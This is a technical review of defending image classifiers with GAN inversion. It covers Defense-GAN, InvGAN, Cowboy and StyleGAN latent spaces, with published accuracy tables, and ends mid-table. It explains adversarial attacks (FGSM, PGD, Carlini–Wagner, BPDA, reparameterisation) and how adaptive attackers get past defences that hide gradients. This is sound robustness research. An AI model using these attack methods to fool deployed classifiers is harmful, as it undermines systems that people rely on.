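# Defending image classifiers with GAN inversion: procedures, convergence guarantees and adaptive attacks

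## Adversarial perturbations, generators and projection

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". A small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often invisible to a person, can make it return the wrong label. GAN inversion is one way to try to undo such changes. The defender takes a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that has learned to produce images like those in some collection, and searches for the image it can produce that is closest to the input. The classifier then labels that image instead of the input.

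In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and nobody has eliminated the vulnerability since. Robustness has improved, but in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still judge neural networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

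### Perturbations and budgets

Let x be a clean image, represented as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change, with one number per pixel, that an attacker adds to x so that the classifier misclassifies the result, x' = x + δ. The change has to be small because a large enough one would turn x into a picture of something else. Researchers usually measure its size with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel.

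These norms can disagree badly. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and on one such image the numbers come out like this:

| Change to one 28 × 28 image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel by 0.3 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| one pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a 5 × 5 patch from black to white | 25 | 5 | 1 |

Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The white patch is a smaller change than this in the ℓ2 norm, but more than three times larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

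The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. A budget can't be interpreted without its norm. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST permits perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.4, while Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, fooled an undefended MNIST classifier with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm averaged 2.05. Budgets also simplify the threat, since real attackers can rotate an image or put a sticker on the object. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

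Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Ideally, it would count the images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can only lower, because no attack can search every perturbation within the budget.

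### FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner

Random noise is a poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST and found perturbations that reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.058 per pixel (an ℓ2 norm of roughly 1.6). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. So the direction of δ matters far more than its length, and attackers find the direction from the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels.

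The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the classifier's loss and y the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it along with an explanation of why so crude a step works. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The change per pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows with n, and an image has many pixels. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM pushed the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

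Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller gradient-sign steps and clips the image back into the budget after each one. "Projected" refers to this clipping, not to a generator. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. This conjecture concerns ordinary classifiers and does not cover defences that make the gradients useless.

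The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier returns the label the attacker wants, and a search over the constant c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used it to break defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image.

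### Three attackers

The same attack can fail or succeed depending on what the attacker knows, and much of the disagreement over defences comes down to this.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights but can usually submit images and read the labels it returns. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute classifier, then creates perturbations that fool the substitute. These perturbations often transfer in part to the original model. Szegedy and colleagues found that images built to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with a different number of units, while images built to fool the second caused only a 6.6% error rate in the first.

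A classifier-only attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients, but ignores any defence in front of it. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to account for it. For a GAN inversion defence, this means knowing the generator, the search procedure and its settings.

An experiment by Carlini and Wagner shows how much these last two can differ. They tested an MNIST classifier trained to put adversarial images in an eleventh class. In the classifier-only test, it caught 98.5% of images built against the ordinary ten-class network. When the attack targeted the eleven-class network directly, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

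Carlini and colleagues therefore see very little use in non-adaptive evaluations. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. The defender may keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided the attacker may know their distribution. This exception matters here because a search for the closest generated image often starts from random points.

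### Generators and their range

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real collection. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two against each other in a single objective, which D tries to make large and G tries to make small:

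E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average runs over real images and the second over random latent codes. Training alternates between the discriminator, which takes one or more gradient steps towards telling real from generated images, and the generator, which takes a step towards images that the discriminator will rate as real. With unlimited capacity and a perfectly trained discriminator, the generated images end up following exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and D returns ½ everywhere. Actual networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with neural networks the objective is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence conditions do not hold. One well-known failure is collapse, in which the generator maps many different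 latent codes to the same image.

After training, the defender can discard the discriminator. What counts from then on is the range of the generator, the set of all images G(z) that it can produce. Frequency no longer matters: a way of drawing a 7 that turns up once in a million random samples is still in the range, and a search can in principle reach it. A 7 that no latent code produces is out of reach however long the search runs. The distance from a clean image x to the range is its representation error,

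r = min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂.

A generator that has collapsed onto a few styles of digit will have a large r on all the others. Inverting the generator is one way to find such gaps. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) treats the lack of a suitable z as a sign that the generator cannot model the image, or some attribute of it.

The range also excludes almost every possible image. If z has 20 entries, for example, the range is at most a 20-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST-sized images.

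### The manifold hypothesis

The defence relies on this thinness and on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set (a manifold, roughly a smooth surface) within the space of all possible pixel values. On this view, adversarial perturbations push an image off that set, and moving it back should remove them.

The first half of the assumption has decent support. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial, but one of the arguments it cites is that randomly chosen pixels practically never form a meaningful picture. Measuring the dimension is harder. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on MNIST images of the digit 1; seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. Salvatore and colleagues studied CIFAR-10,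 a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input dimensions. They estimated that the natural images in each class have roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, while the set of inputs that an ordinary classifier confidently assigns to a class has about 3,060. If that is right, inputs that get a wrong label lie close to an image in almost any direction, and restricting the classifier's inputs to a low-dimensional surface removes most of those directions.

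Images probably do not lie on a single smooth surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that different classes have different dimensions and argued for several separate manifolds. But a standard generator is a continuous function of z, so if the latent codes fill one connected space, its range is connected too. To cover two separate classes, the range must also contain images in between that belong to neither.

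*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on whether perturbations leave the manifold. Stutz et al. built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and moved each adversarial image to the nearest point on the manifold. This almost always recovered the original letter, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The result is good evidence about the geometry, but it supports the defence less than it appears to, because the search held the letter and font fixed at their true values and a defender does not know which letter the image shows.

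Suppose the generator's range were a flat 20-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space. Moving to the nearest point on it would shrink a perturbation in a random direction to about √(20/784), or 16%, of its length, so an ℓ2 norm of 8.4 would fall to about 1.3. But attackers do not choose directions at random, and a perturbation along the surface would not shrink at all.

Stutz and colleagues also found such perturbations, for example a change that removes the tail of a handwritten 8, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) likewise reports that attacks that stay on the manifold have to move the image considerably further. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), by contrast, reports higher success rates for on-manifold attacks on real data.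 Because the true manifold is unknown, all of these results on real images use approximations of it, and the approximations differ. It seems safest to treat the hypothesis as a fair description of what attackers do when unconstrained, not as a limit on what they can do.

### The inversion objective

GAN inversion means finding a latent code whose image matches a given image. As a defence it comes down to one formula. Given an input x', which may or may not carry a perturbation, find

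ẑ = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x'‖₂²,

and return the classifier's label for G(ẑ). Replacing x' by G(ẑ) is the projection of x' onto the generator's range. In practice the word also covers the closest image that the search manages to find. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built their defence on this formula, and put forward the removal of adversarial noise as a hypothesis.

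Most work on inversion has had purposes other than defense. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for editing photographs, where the goal is to reproduce the given image as faithfully as possible. A defender has only the perturbed image x' and wants to recover the clean image x. A generator flexible enough to match x' exactly would reproduce the perturbation too.

Anyone building or judging such a defence has three things to establish, the first being whether the search finds the minimum. G is a deep nonlinear network, so the loss is generally non-convex in z, and gradient descent can stop at a code whose image is far from the closest image to the input that G can produce. This affects clean inputs as much as attacked ones.

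Even a perfect search finds the image in the generator's range closest to x', which may not be close to the clean image x. Its distance from x depends on the representation error r and on how much of δ lies along the range. The final loss does not determine this distance, because it measures the distance to x' instead.

The classifier may mislabel G(ẑ) even when the search and the generator both work well, because its decision boundary may pass between x and a very good reconstruction of x.

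## Projecting an image by gradient descent: Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN inverts the generator directly by running gradient descent on the latent code from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Samangouei and colleagues presented it in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the results below come from their experiments unless otherwise attributed. A few months earlier, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) had proposed a nearly identical method, Invert and Classify, in *The Robust Manifold Defense*.

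### The procedure

The defender trains the generator once, and then repeats steps 2 to 5 for every image that arrives.

1. Train a GAN on clean images. It needs no labels.
2. Given an input x', draw R latent codes at random from a normal distribution.
3. From each code, take L gradient steps, z ← z − η ∇_z ‖G(z) − x'‖₂², where η is the step size.
4. Of the R codes that result, keep the one whose image is closest to x', and call it ẑ.
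5. Give G(ẑ) to the classifier and return its label.

Each gradient step in the third stage takes one forward pass through the generator, to compute G(z), and one backward pass, to compute how the difference between G(z) and x' changes with each entry of z. The generator's weights stay fixed. With L = 200 and R = 10, a setting that Samangouei and colleagues often used, one image takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

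They used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant that is easier to train stably. Its discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability, and the two networks compete over the difference between the average scores of real and generated images:

E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))].

For MNIST, the generator was a small network with one fully connected layer, followed by three convolutional layers and a final function that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

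The procedure is not specific to any attack and requires no changes to the classifier. Much of its appeal is that a defender can put it in front of an existing classifier. Invert and Classify, by Ilyas and colleagues, differs in small ways. It searches from a single random code and refuses to classify an input if the closest image found is too far away.

### What a perfect generator would guarantee

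The argument for Defense-GAN starts with clean images. Suppose that both networks have enough capacity, and that training brings the distribution of generated images to that of the real ones. Then, by a result that Samangouei and colleagues take from a related paper of their own group,

E[ min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖₂ ] → 0,

where the average runs over clean images x, and G_t is the generator after t steps of training. In other words, the average representation error r goes to zero. The projection then returns almost exactly the image that went in, and the classifier should do as well as before.

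This result gives reason to expect that the defence is harmless, but not that it works. The average covers only clean images, so it does not show where the projection sends x + δ. A generator that could produce every possible image would also have no representation error, but projecting onto its range would remove no noise. Matching the real distribution does not quite rule out such a generator, because the search can reach images that random sampling would almost never produce. For attacked images, Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesise that the projection reduces adversarial noise, reasoning that the noise follows a different distribution from the training images, so the evidence must come from experiments.

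### Restarts and steps

Defense-GAN's black-box experiments on MNIST used FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 of the 10,000 test images, expanded with synthetic ones, and attacked the other 9,850. In the results below, the target was a small convolutional network trained on reconstructed images, and the substitute was a fully connected network.

| Restarts R | Steps L | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
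|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

The setting R = 10, L = 100 appears twice because it belongs to both series. Its two measurements on clean images differ by 0.8 points, so differences smaller than that probably mean little.

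The number of restarts matters most. With a single start, the classifier mislabeled almost 30% of clean images, so the search was failing badly even without an attack. A run that starts near the codes for a 3 can settle on the best 3 it finds when the input is an 8. Using twenty starts nearly eliminated this problem and raised accuracy on attacked images from 53% to 95%.

Not all images are equally difficult, however. With the classifier trained on original images, one start gave an error rate of 36% on clean images. If every start had the same independent chance of failing on every image, five starts would all fail on only 0.6% of them. The measured error rate at R = 5 was 7.9%. So there seem to be some digits for which nearly every start ends in the wrong place, or which the generator can't reproduce well at all. (The comparison is rough, since the defence selects the closest reconstruction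 and not the one with the correct label.)

More steps also help, up to a point. Going from 25 to 400 steps raised accuracy under attack from 80% to 93%, but at 1,600 steps it fell to 91%. Accuracy on clean images was still rising, so the search had not broken down. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to a long search beginning to reproduce the perturbation. Early steps get the digit roughly right, which removes most of the loss. Much of what remains is δ, and further steps reduce the loss by adjusting the strokes to match whatever part of δ the generator can produce.

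The fall is about 2.5 points, several times the spread they report for these figures, and it also appears with the classifier trained on original images. It is less clear on harder data.

 

Solving the inversion problem more accurately can therefore make the defence worse. Ilyas and colleagues found the same effect in a variant for photographs, which replaces the GAN with an untrained network and searches over the network's weights instead of z. Such a network can eventually reproduce almost any image, so they had to stop the search early. They tuned the stopping point by experiment, and it depended on the strength of the attack. Samangouei and colleagues likewise concede that L and R may be hard to tune for a defender who does not know what attack to expect.

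Extra restarts also bring the reconstruction closer to x', yet accuracy under attack was still rising at R = 20. At 100 steps, bad starting points evidently reduce accuracy more than reproducing the perturbation does.

### Run time

Restarts add little time because they can run in parallel. On one Nvidia GTX Titan X, a graphics card of the time, a search of L = 200 steps took 0.54 seconds per image from one start, 0.68 seconds from ten and 0.83 seconds from twenty. The steps must run one after another, so the time grows in proportion to L. With ten restarts, 25 steps took 0.09 seconds and 100 steps took 0.34 seconds.

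The timings and accuracy figures suggest that a defender with enough GPU memory should raise the number of restarts, R, before the number of steps, L. Twenty restarts of 100 steps took 0.41 seconds and reached 94.6% accuracy under attack. Ten restarts of 400 steps reached only 93.3% and would take about 1.35 seconds if the time keeps growing at the same rate. Samangouei and colleagues' published code also has a setting for the step size η, which the builder must choose together with L because many small steps can cover the same distance as a few large ones.

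The search still takes noticeable time on newer hardware. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) lists Defense-GAN at 0.13 to 0.31 seconds per image when processing one image at a time. That delay is tolerable for checking a single upload but a serious problem for a video stream.

### Larger budgets and harder images

Samangouei and colleagues repeated the experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing with the same image size and number of classes as MNIST. With L = 400 and R = 10, black-box FGSM gave these accuracies:

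| ℓ∞ budget ε | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

On MNIST, tripling the budget costs under six points. On Fashion-MNIST it costs 37.

Samangouei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation, and point out that even a person has difficulty recognising the clothes at 0.3. This can only be part of the explanation. In their tests at the same budget, adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images, beat Defense-GAN in six of eight combinations of classifier and substitute, and reached 78% accuracy in the best case. So the attacked images still contained enough information to identify most of the clothes, at least for a classifier trained on the same attack at the same strength, and the projection was losing some of that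 information.

Adversarial training was much less consistent, though. On MNIST, its accuracy over the same eight combinations ranged from 11% to 98%, while Defense-GAN stayed between 88% and 94%. The accuracy of MagNet, an earlier defence that cleans the image with a single pass through a trained network, ranged from 46% to 76%. Defense-GAN's consistency in these tests is some advantage to defenders who cannot predict which classifier or attack they will face, but the tests involve one weak, single-step attack.

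Lengthening the search also affects clothing images differently from MNIST digits. Between 800 and 1,600 steps, accuracy under attack fell from 55.2% to 53.4% for a classifier trained on reconstructions, which is within the reported spread, and rose from 46.4% to 49.5% for one trained on originals. A builder therefore can't assume that extra steps start to do harm at the same point as on MNIST.

### Training the classifier on originals or reconstructions

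A defender can keep the classifier trained on the original images or retrain it on their reconstructions G(ẑ). With a perfect generator, the choice would not matter, since the reconstructions would be identical to the originals. It made little difference on MNIST, where the two versions scored within one point of each other in the eight black-box combinations.

On Fashion-MNIST the gap was sometimes large. With L = 200 and R = 10, the classifier trained on reconstructions labelled 91% of clean images correctly, against 84% for the one trained on originals. The generator presumably loses some details, such as texture or the edge of a collar, that a classifier trained on originals relies on. Under attack, neither classifier was consistently more accurate. Training on reconstructions was better by a point or two in one case, and training on originals was better by eight points (61% to 53%) in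 another.

To retrain the classifier on reconstructions, the defender must invert the whole training set. At 0.68 seconds per image, the 50,000 training images that Samangouei and colleagues used would take more than nine hours on their GPU. It makes sense to first measure the existing classifier's accuracy on reconstructions of clean images, because if it barely drops, retraining has little to gain.

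### Detecting an attack from the reconstruction error

The search also produces a number that can serve as an alarm. A generator trained on clean images should come closer to a clean image than to an attacked one, so the defender can set a threshold θ and report an attack whenever

‖G(ẑ) − x'‖₂² > θ.

A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. Samangouei and colleagues therefore varied θ and plotted the share of attacked images caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged. The method detected FGSM attacks well when L and R were large. The number of restarts was again very important, because a clean image whose search ends at a poor code has a large error, as an attacked image does.

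At small budgets, detection became difficult without many false alarms. A little geometry explains why. Suppose the search leaves an error of length e on the clean image, and δ is perpendicular both to that error and to the generator's range. By Pythagoras, the squared error on the attacked image is

e² + ‖δ‖₂².

If FGSM changes all 784 pixels by 0.3, the second term, ‖δ‖₂², is 784 × 0.09 = 70.6. Reducing the budget to 0.1 makes it nine times smaller, about 7.8. The error e² does not depend on the attack, but it varies between clean images because some people write a plain 7 and others add a bar and a flourish. Once ‖δ‖₂² is smaller than this variation, no threshold separates clean images from attacked ones.

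This was less of a problem on MNIST than it may seem, because the projection works best on the small FGSM perturbations that escape detection (98.6% accuracy at 0.1). But detection and removal both depend on δ pointing away from the generator's range. A perturbation along the range adds little or nothing to the reconstruction error, and the projection does not remove it.

### The original white-box results

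Samangouei and colleagues also ran what they called white-box attacks, which were attempts at adaptive attacks in this report's terms. They gave the attacker even the R random starting codes, and found that withholding them made little difference.

Besides FGSM and CW, they used RAND+FGSM, which takes a small random step before the gradient step. They also tested on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They reduced these to 64 × 64 colour images and had the classifiers tell men from women. Each range below covers four classifiers, with L = 200 on all three datasets, R = 10 on the first two and R = 2 on CelebA.

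| Dataset and attack | No defence | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM at 0.3 | 2–33% | 8–19% | 96–99% |
| MNIST, CW | 3–14% | 2–4% | 92–99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM at 0.3 | 8–14% | 9–17% | 63–90% |
| CelebA, FGSM at 0.3 | 5–10% | 9–11% | 91–93% |
| CelebA, CW | 4–7% | 10% | 75–82% |

The convolutional network called classifier A labelled 99.7% of clean MNIST images correctly without any defence. With Defense-GAN, its accuracy was 98.8% under FGSM and 98.9% under CW, so the attacks had almost no effect. On CelebA, CW reduced accuracy noticeably more, but accuracy stayed far above that of the undefended classifiers. RAND+FGSM gave much the same results as FGSM.

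Their explanation is the search loop. To improve a perturbation by gradient descent, the attacker has to know how the final label responds to each pixel of x'. Going back through the classifier and the generator is easy, but ẑ depends on x' through all L steps of the search. The attacker must "unroll" the loop and differentiate through every step. Write S_t for the matrix of derivatives of the code after t steps with respect to the pixels of x'. The starting code is random and does not depend on the image, so S_0 = 0, and differentiating the update rule gives

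S_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) S_t + 2η A_tᵀ,

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives with respect to z) and A_t contains the derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to z. Samangouei and colleagues argue that this calculation becomes increasingly prohibitive as L grows. Ilyas and colleagues relied on the same obstacle for their own method, whose search takes thousands of steps.

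The computation required is a weak barrier by itself, because automatic differentiation can obtain the gradient with a modest multiple of the computation used by the search, given enough memory to store or recompute the steps. Repeated multiplication by I − ηH_t is a more serious difficulty. In a direction where that factor is 1.05, a contribution from the first step grows about 17,000-fold over 200 steps, and the resulting gradient is useless for finding perturbations. Perturbations that defeat the defence may still exist, even if this method can't find them.

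They also support their explanation by noting that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was lower, at 94.7%, with only 25 steps. A longer loop seems to help, but it helps on clean images too. In the black-box series above, clean accuracy rose from 92.7% at 25 steps to 98.6% at 200. Better reconstructions could therefore explain the whole improvement, even if the attack became no harder.

The white-box and black-box results also seem inconsistent. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.3, classifier A behind Defense-GAN kept 88% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 48% to 59% under the black-box version, with the same L and R. A white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack, so white-box accuracy should be no higher. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern as a sign that a defence is hiding useful gradients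 from the attacker. They later tested the claim with attacks that do not differentiate through the loop.

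## Choosing an encoder or a larger generator for the inversion

Defense-GAN's search is slow and depends on where it starts, and a small GAN can't reproduce complicated images well. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown Defense-GAN to be effective on CIFAR-10. That may be because it reduces accuracy even on clean images. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) later put it in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy on clean images fell from 95% to 44%.

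An encoder is a network that returns a latent code for an image in a single pass, which can save time. A larger generator can produce more complicated images, but it may also reproduce more of the perturbation.

### Starting the search from an encoder: InvGAN

Lin and colleagues' method, InvGAN, takes a trained generator, keeps its weights fixed, and trains an encoder Enc to undo it. This requires no images. Each training step draws a random code z, generates G(z), and asks the encoder to recover z from it. The loss, averaged over random codes, is

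100 · max(‖G(z) − G(Enc(G(z)))‖, τ) + ‖z − Enc(G(z))‖ + L_adv.

The first term reduces the distance between the reconstruction and the image until it is within τ. The second reduces the distance between the encoder's output and the true code. L_adv uses a new discriminator, trained to distinguish G(z) from its reconstruction, to discourage blur. Lin and colleagues avoid training on real images because the generator can't produce many of them, and minimising the squared error on those images makes reconstructions blurry. Data-free training also suits a defender whose data supplier will release a GAN but not the images it was trained on.

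They prove that an encoder that is accurate on its training codes will, with high probability, also be accurate on new random codes. The proof requires a training code close to each new one, which is hard to satisfy in a 128-dimensional latent space, where two random codes typically lie about 16 apart. The theorem also covers only generated images, so it gives no guarantee for a photograph or an attacked image.

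At test time the encoder only supplies the starting point, z₀ = Enc(x'), and gradient descent continues from there. Lin and colleagues compared the options on clean CIFAR-10 images, using a simple generator:

| Inversion method | Mean squared error | Reconstructions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| gradient search, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 59% |

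The search that came closest in pixels preserved the label least often. A plausible reason is that a code can match the colours and layout of a photograph without producing a recognisable object, while the encoder learned only from images that came from typical codes. The extra 200 steps did not improve accuracy. Lin and colleagues keep them, and use 1,000 in their defence tests, partly because they offer some protection against attacks on the whole pipeline. This protection relies on the same obstacle to gradients as Defense-GAN, and it is a weak reason to run a slow search.

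The defence tests gave these accuracies. FGSM had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the greyscale datasets and 8/255 on the colour ones.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | FGSM | CW | RP | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 98% | 83% | 96% | 92% | 79% |
| MNIST, InvGAN | 99% | 78% | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 81% | 34% | 80% | 54% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, InvGAN | 88% | 28% | 87% | 49% | 71% |
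| CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN | 44% | 43% | 44% | 44% | – |
| CIFAR-10, InvGAN | 66% | 60% | 58% | 61% | – |
| CelebA, Defense-GAN | 89% | 88% | 88% | 89% | – |
| CelebA, InvGAN | 93% | 90% | 92% | 90% | – |

FGSM and CW here attack only the classifier. The reparameterisation attack (RP) accounts for the defence by computing gradients through the encoder and generator in place of the search. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real projection but computes gradients through a simple substitute, such as a function that returns the image unchanged.

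The encoder raises clean accuracy on every dataset, and by 22 points on CIFAR-10. Its effect on robustness is harder to judge. On both greyscale datasets, InvGAN does worse than Defense-GAN under FGSM, and both adaptive attacks do less damage than FGSM. An attacker who knows the defence can use the FGSM images instead, so InvGAN's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is at most 28% at that perturbation budget. Lin and colleagues left BPDA out on the colour datasets because it added intense, visible noise. They take this as a sign that InvGAN is hard to attack with small perturbations, but it could equally mean that BPDA was a poor attack.

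Under FGSM, Defense-GAN's accuracy here is also at least 13 points lower on MNIST and 29 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than in the original white-box tests by Samangouei and colleagues at the same budget. Samangouei is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause. The papers use different generators and classifiers, and accuracy probably depends heavily on them.

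Lin and colleagues measure speed in "effective" iterations, the number of restarts multiplied by the number of steps, and by this measure InvGAN is much faster. The measure overstates InvGAN's speed because it counts parallel restarts as if they took as long as extra steps. Based on Samangouei and colleagues' timings, 1,000 steps from one start would take about 2.7 seconds on their GPU, four times as long as ten restarts of 200 steps. The encoder saves time only if the builder also cuts the number of steps, which the CIFAR-10 comparison suggests is possible.

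InvGAN also changes how attacks are detected, comparing the input and its projection by their features in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of their pixels. The area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.65 to 0.81 for FGSM on CIFAR-10. For the RP attack, it was close to chance, at 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CelebA.

### Steering the search with the discriminator: Cowboy

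Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, keep the discriminator after training and use it in the search. Their method, Cowboy, minimises

‖G(z) − x'‖₂² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z)).

They derive this loss by treating the difference between G(z) and x' as Gaussian noise with variance σ², and D(G(z)) as the probability that the reconstruction is realistic. If the two are independent, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density times D(G(z)) is this loss plus a constant. A smaller σ gives more weight to matching the input and less to the discriminator. The discriminator term should help where the generator's range includes unrealistic images, such as those halfway between two classes.

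Santhanam and Grnarova compared Cowboy with Defense-GAN using 5,000 steps and five attacks on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Cowboy matched or beat Defense-GAN in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset, by five points on average. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, Cowboy reached 53% and Defense-GAN 42%.

However, some of the absolute figures are poor. On MNIST, Cowboy kept 81% accuracy under PGD but only 15% under the basic iterative method, which is almost the same attack. The gap probably reflects different attack settings, and a defender should plan for the lower figure. In one case, a mild attack on Fashion-MNIST, cleaning the images reduced the classifier's accuracy from 50% to 34%. Santhanam and Grnarova do not report accuracy on unattacked images after cleaning, because they intend to clean only inputs that the discriminator has flagged.

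All five attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker could try to raise the discriminator's score along with the classifier's error, which may not be hard. In Santhanam and Grnarova's toy example with two clusters of points, the discriminator gave high scores to regions where it had no training data.

### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Anyone building this defense for larger photographs will probably start from StyleGAN, a family of generators best known for realistic faces. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) describes its two stages. A mapping network turns the random code z into a style code w of 512 numbers, and the image generator then receives a copy of w at each of several layers (18 for a 1,024 × 1,024 image). Early layers control broad features such as pose and face shape, and later ones control finer details. W is the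 set of style codes that the mapping network produces.

Many real faces have no accurate match in W. The usual remedy is W+, which gives every layer its own style code, so the search adjusts 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. Tov and colleagues point out that the name W+ is ambiguous. Some papers require each of the 18 codes to be one the mapping network could have produced, and others allow any values, which enlarges the range further. StyleGAN also adds random noise maps at each layer to vary details like the position of individual hairs, and an inversion can fit these too.

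The flat-surface estimate from the first section, √(dimensions of the range / dimensions of the image), roughly indicates how much this weakens the defence. A colour image of this size has about 3.1 million values.

| What the search adjusts | Free numbers | Share of a random perturbation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| one style code (W) | 512 | 1.3% |
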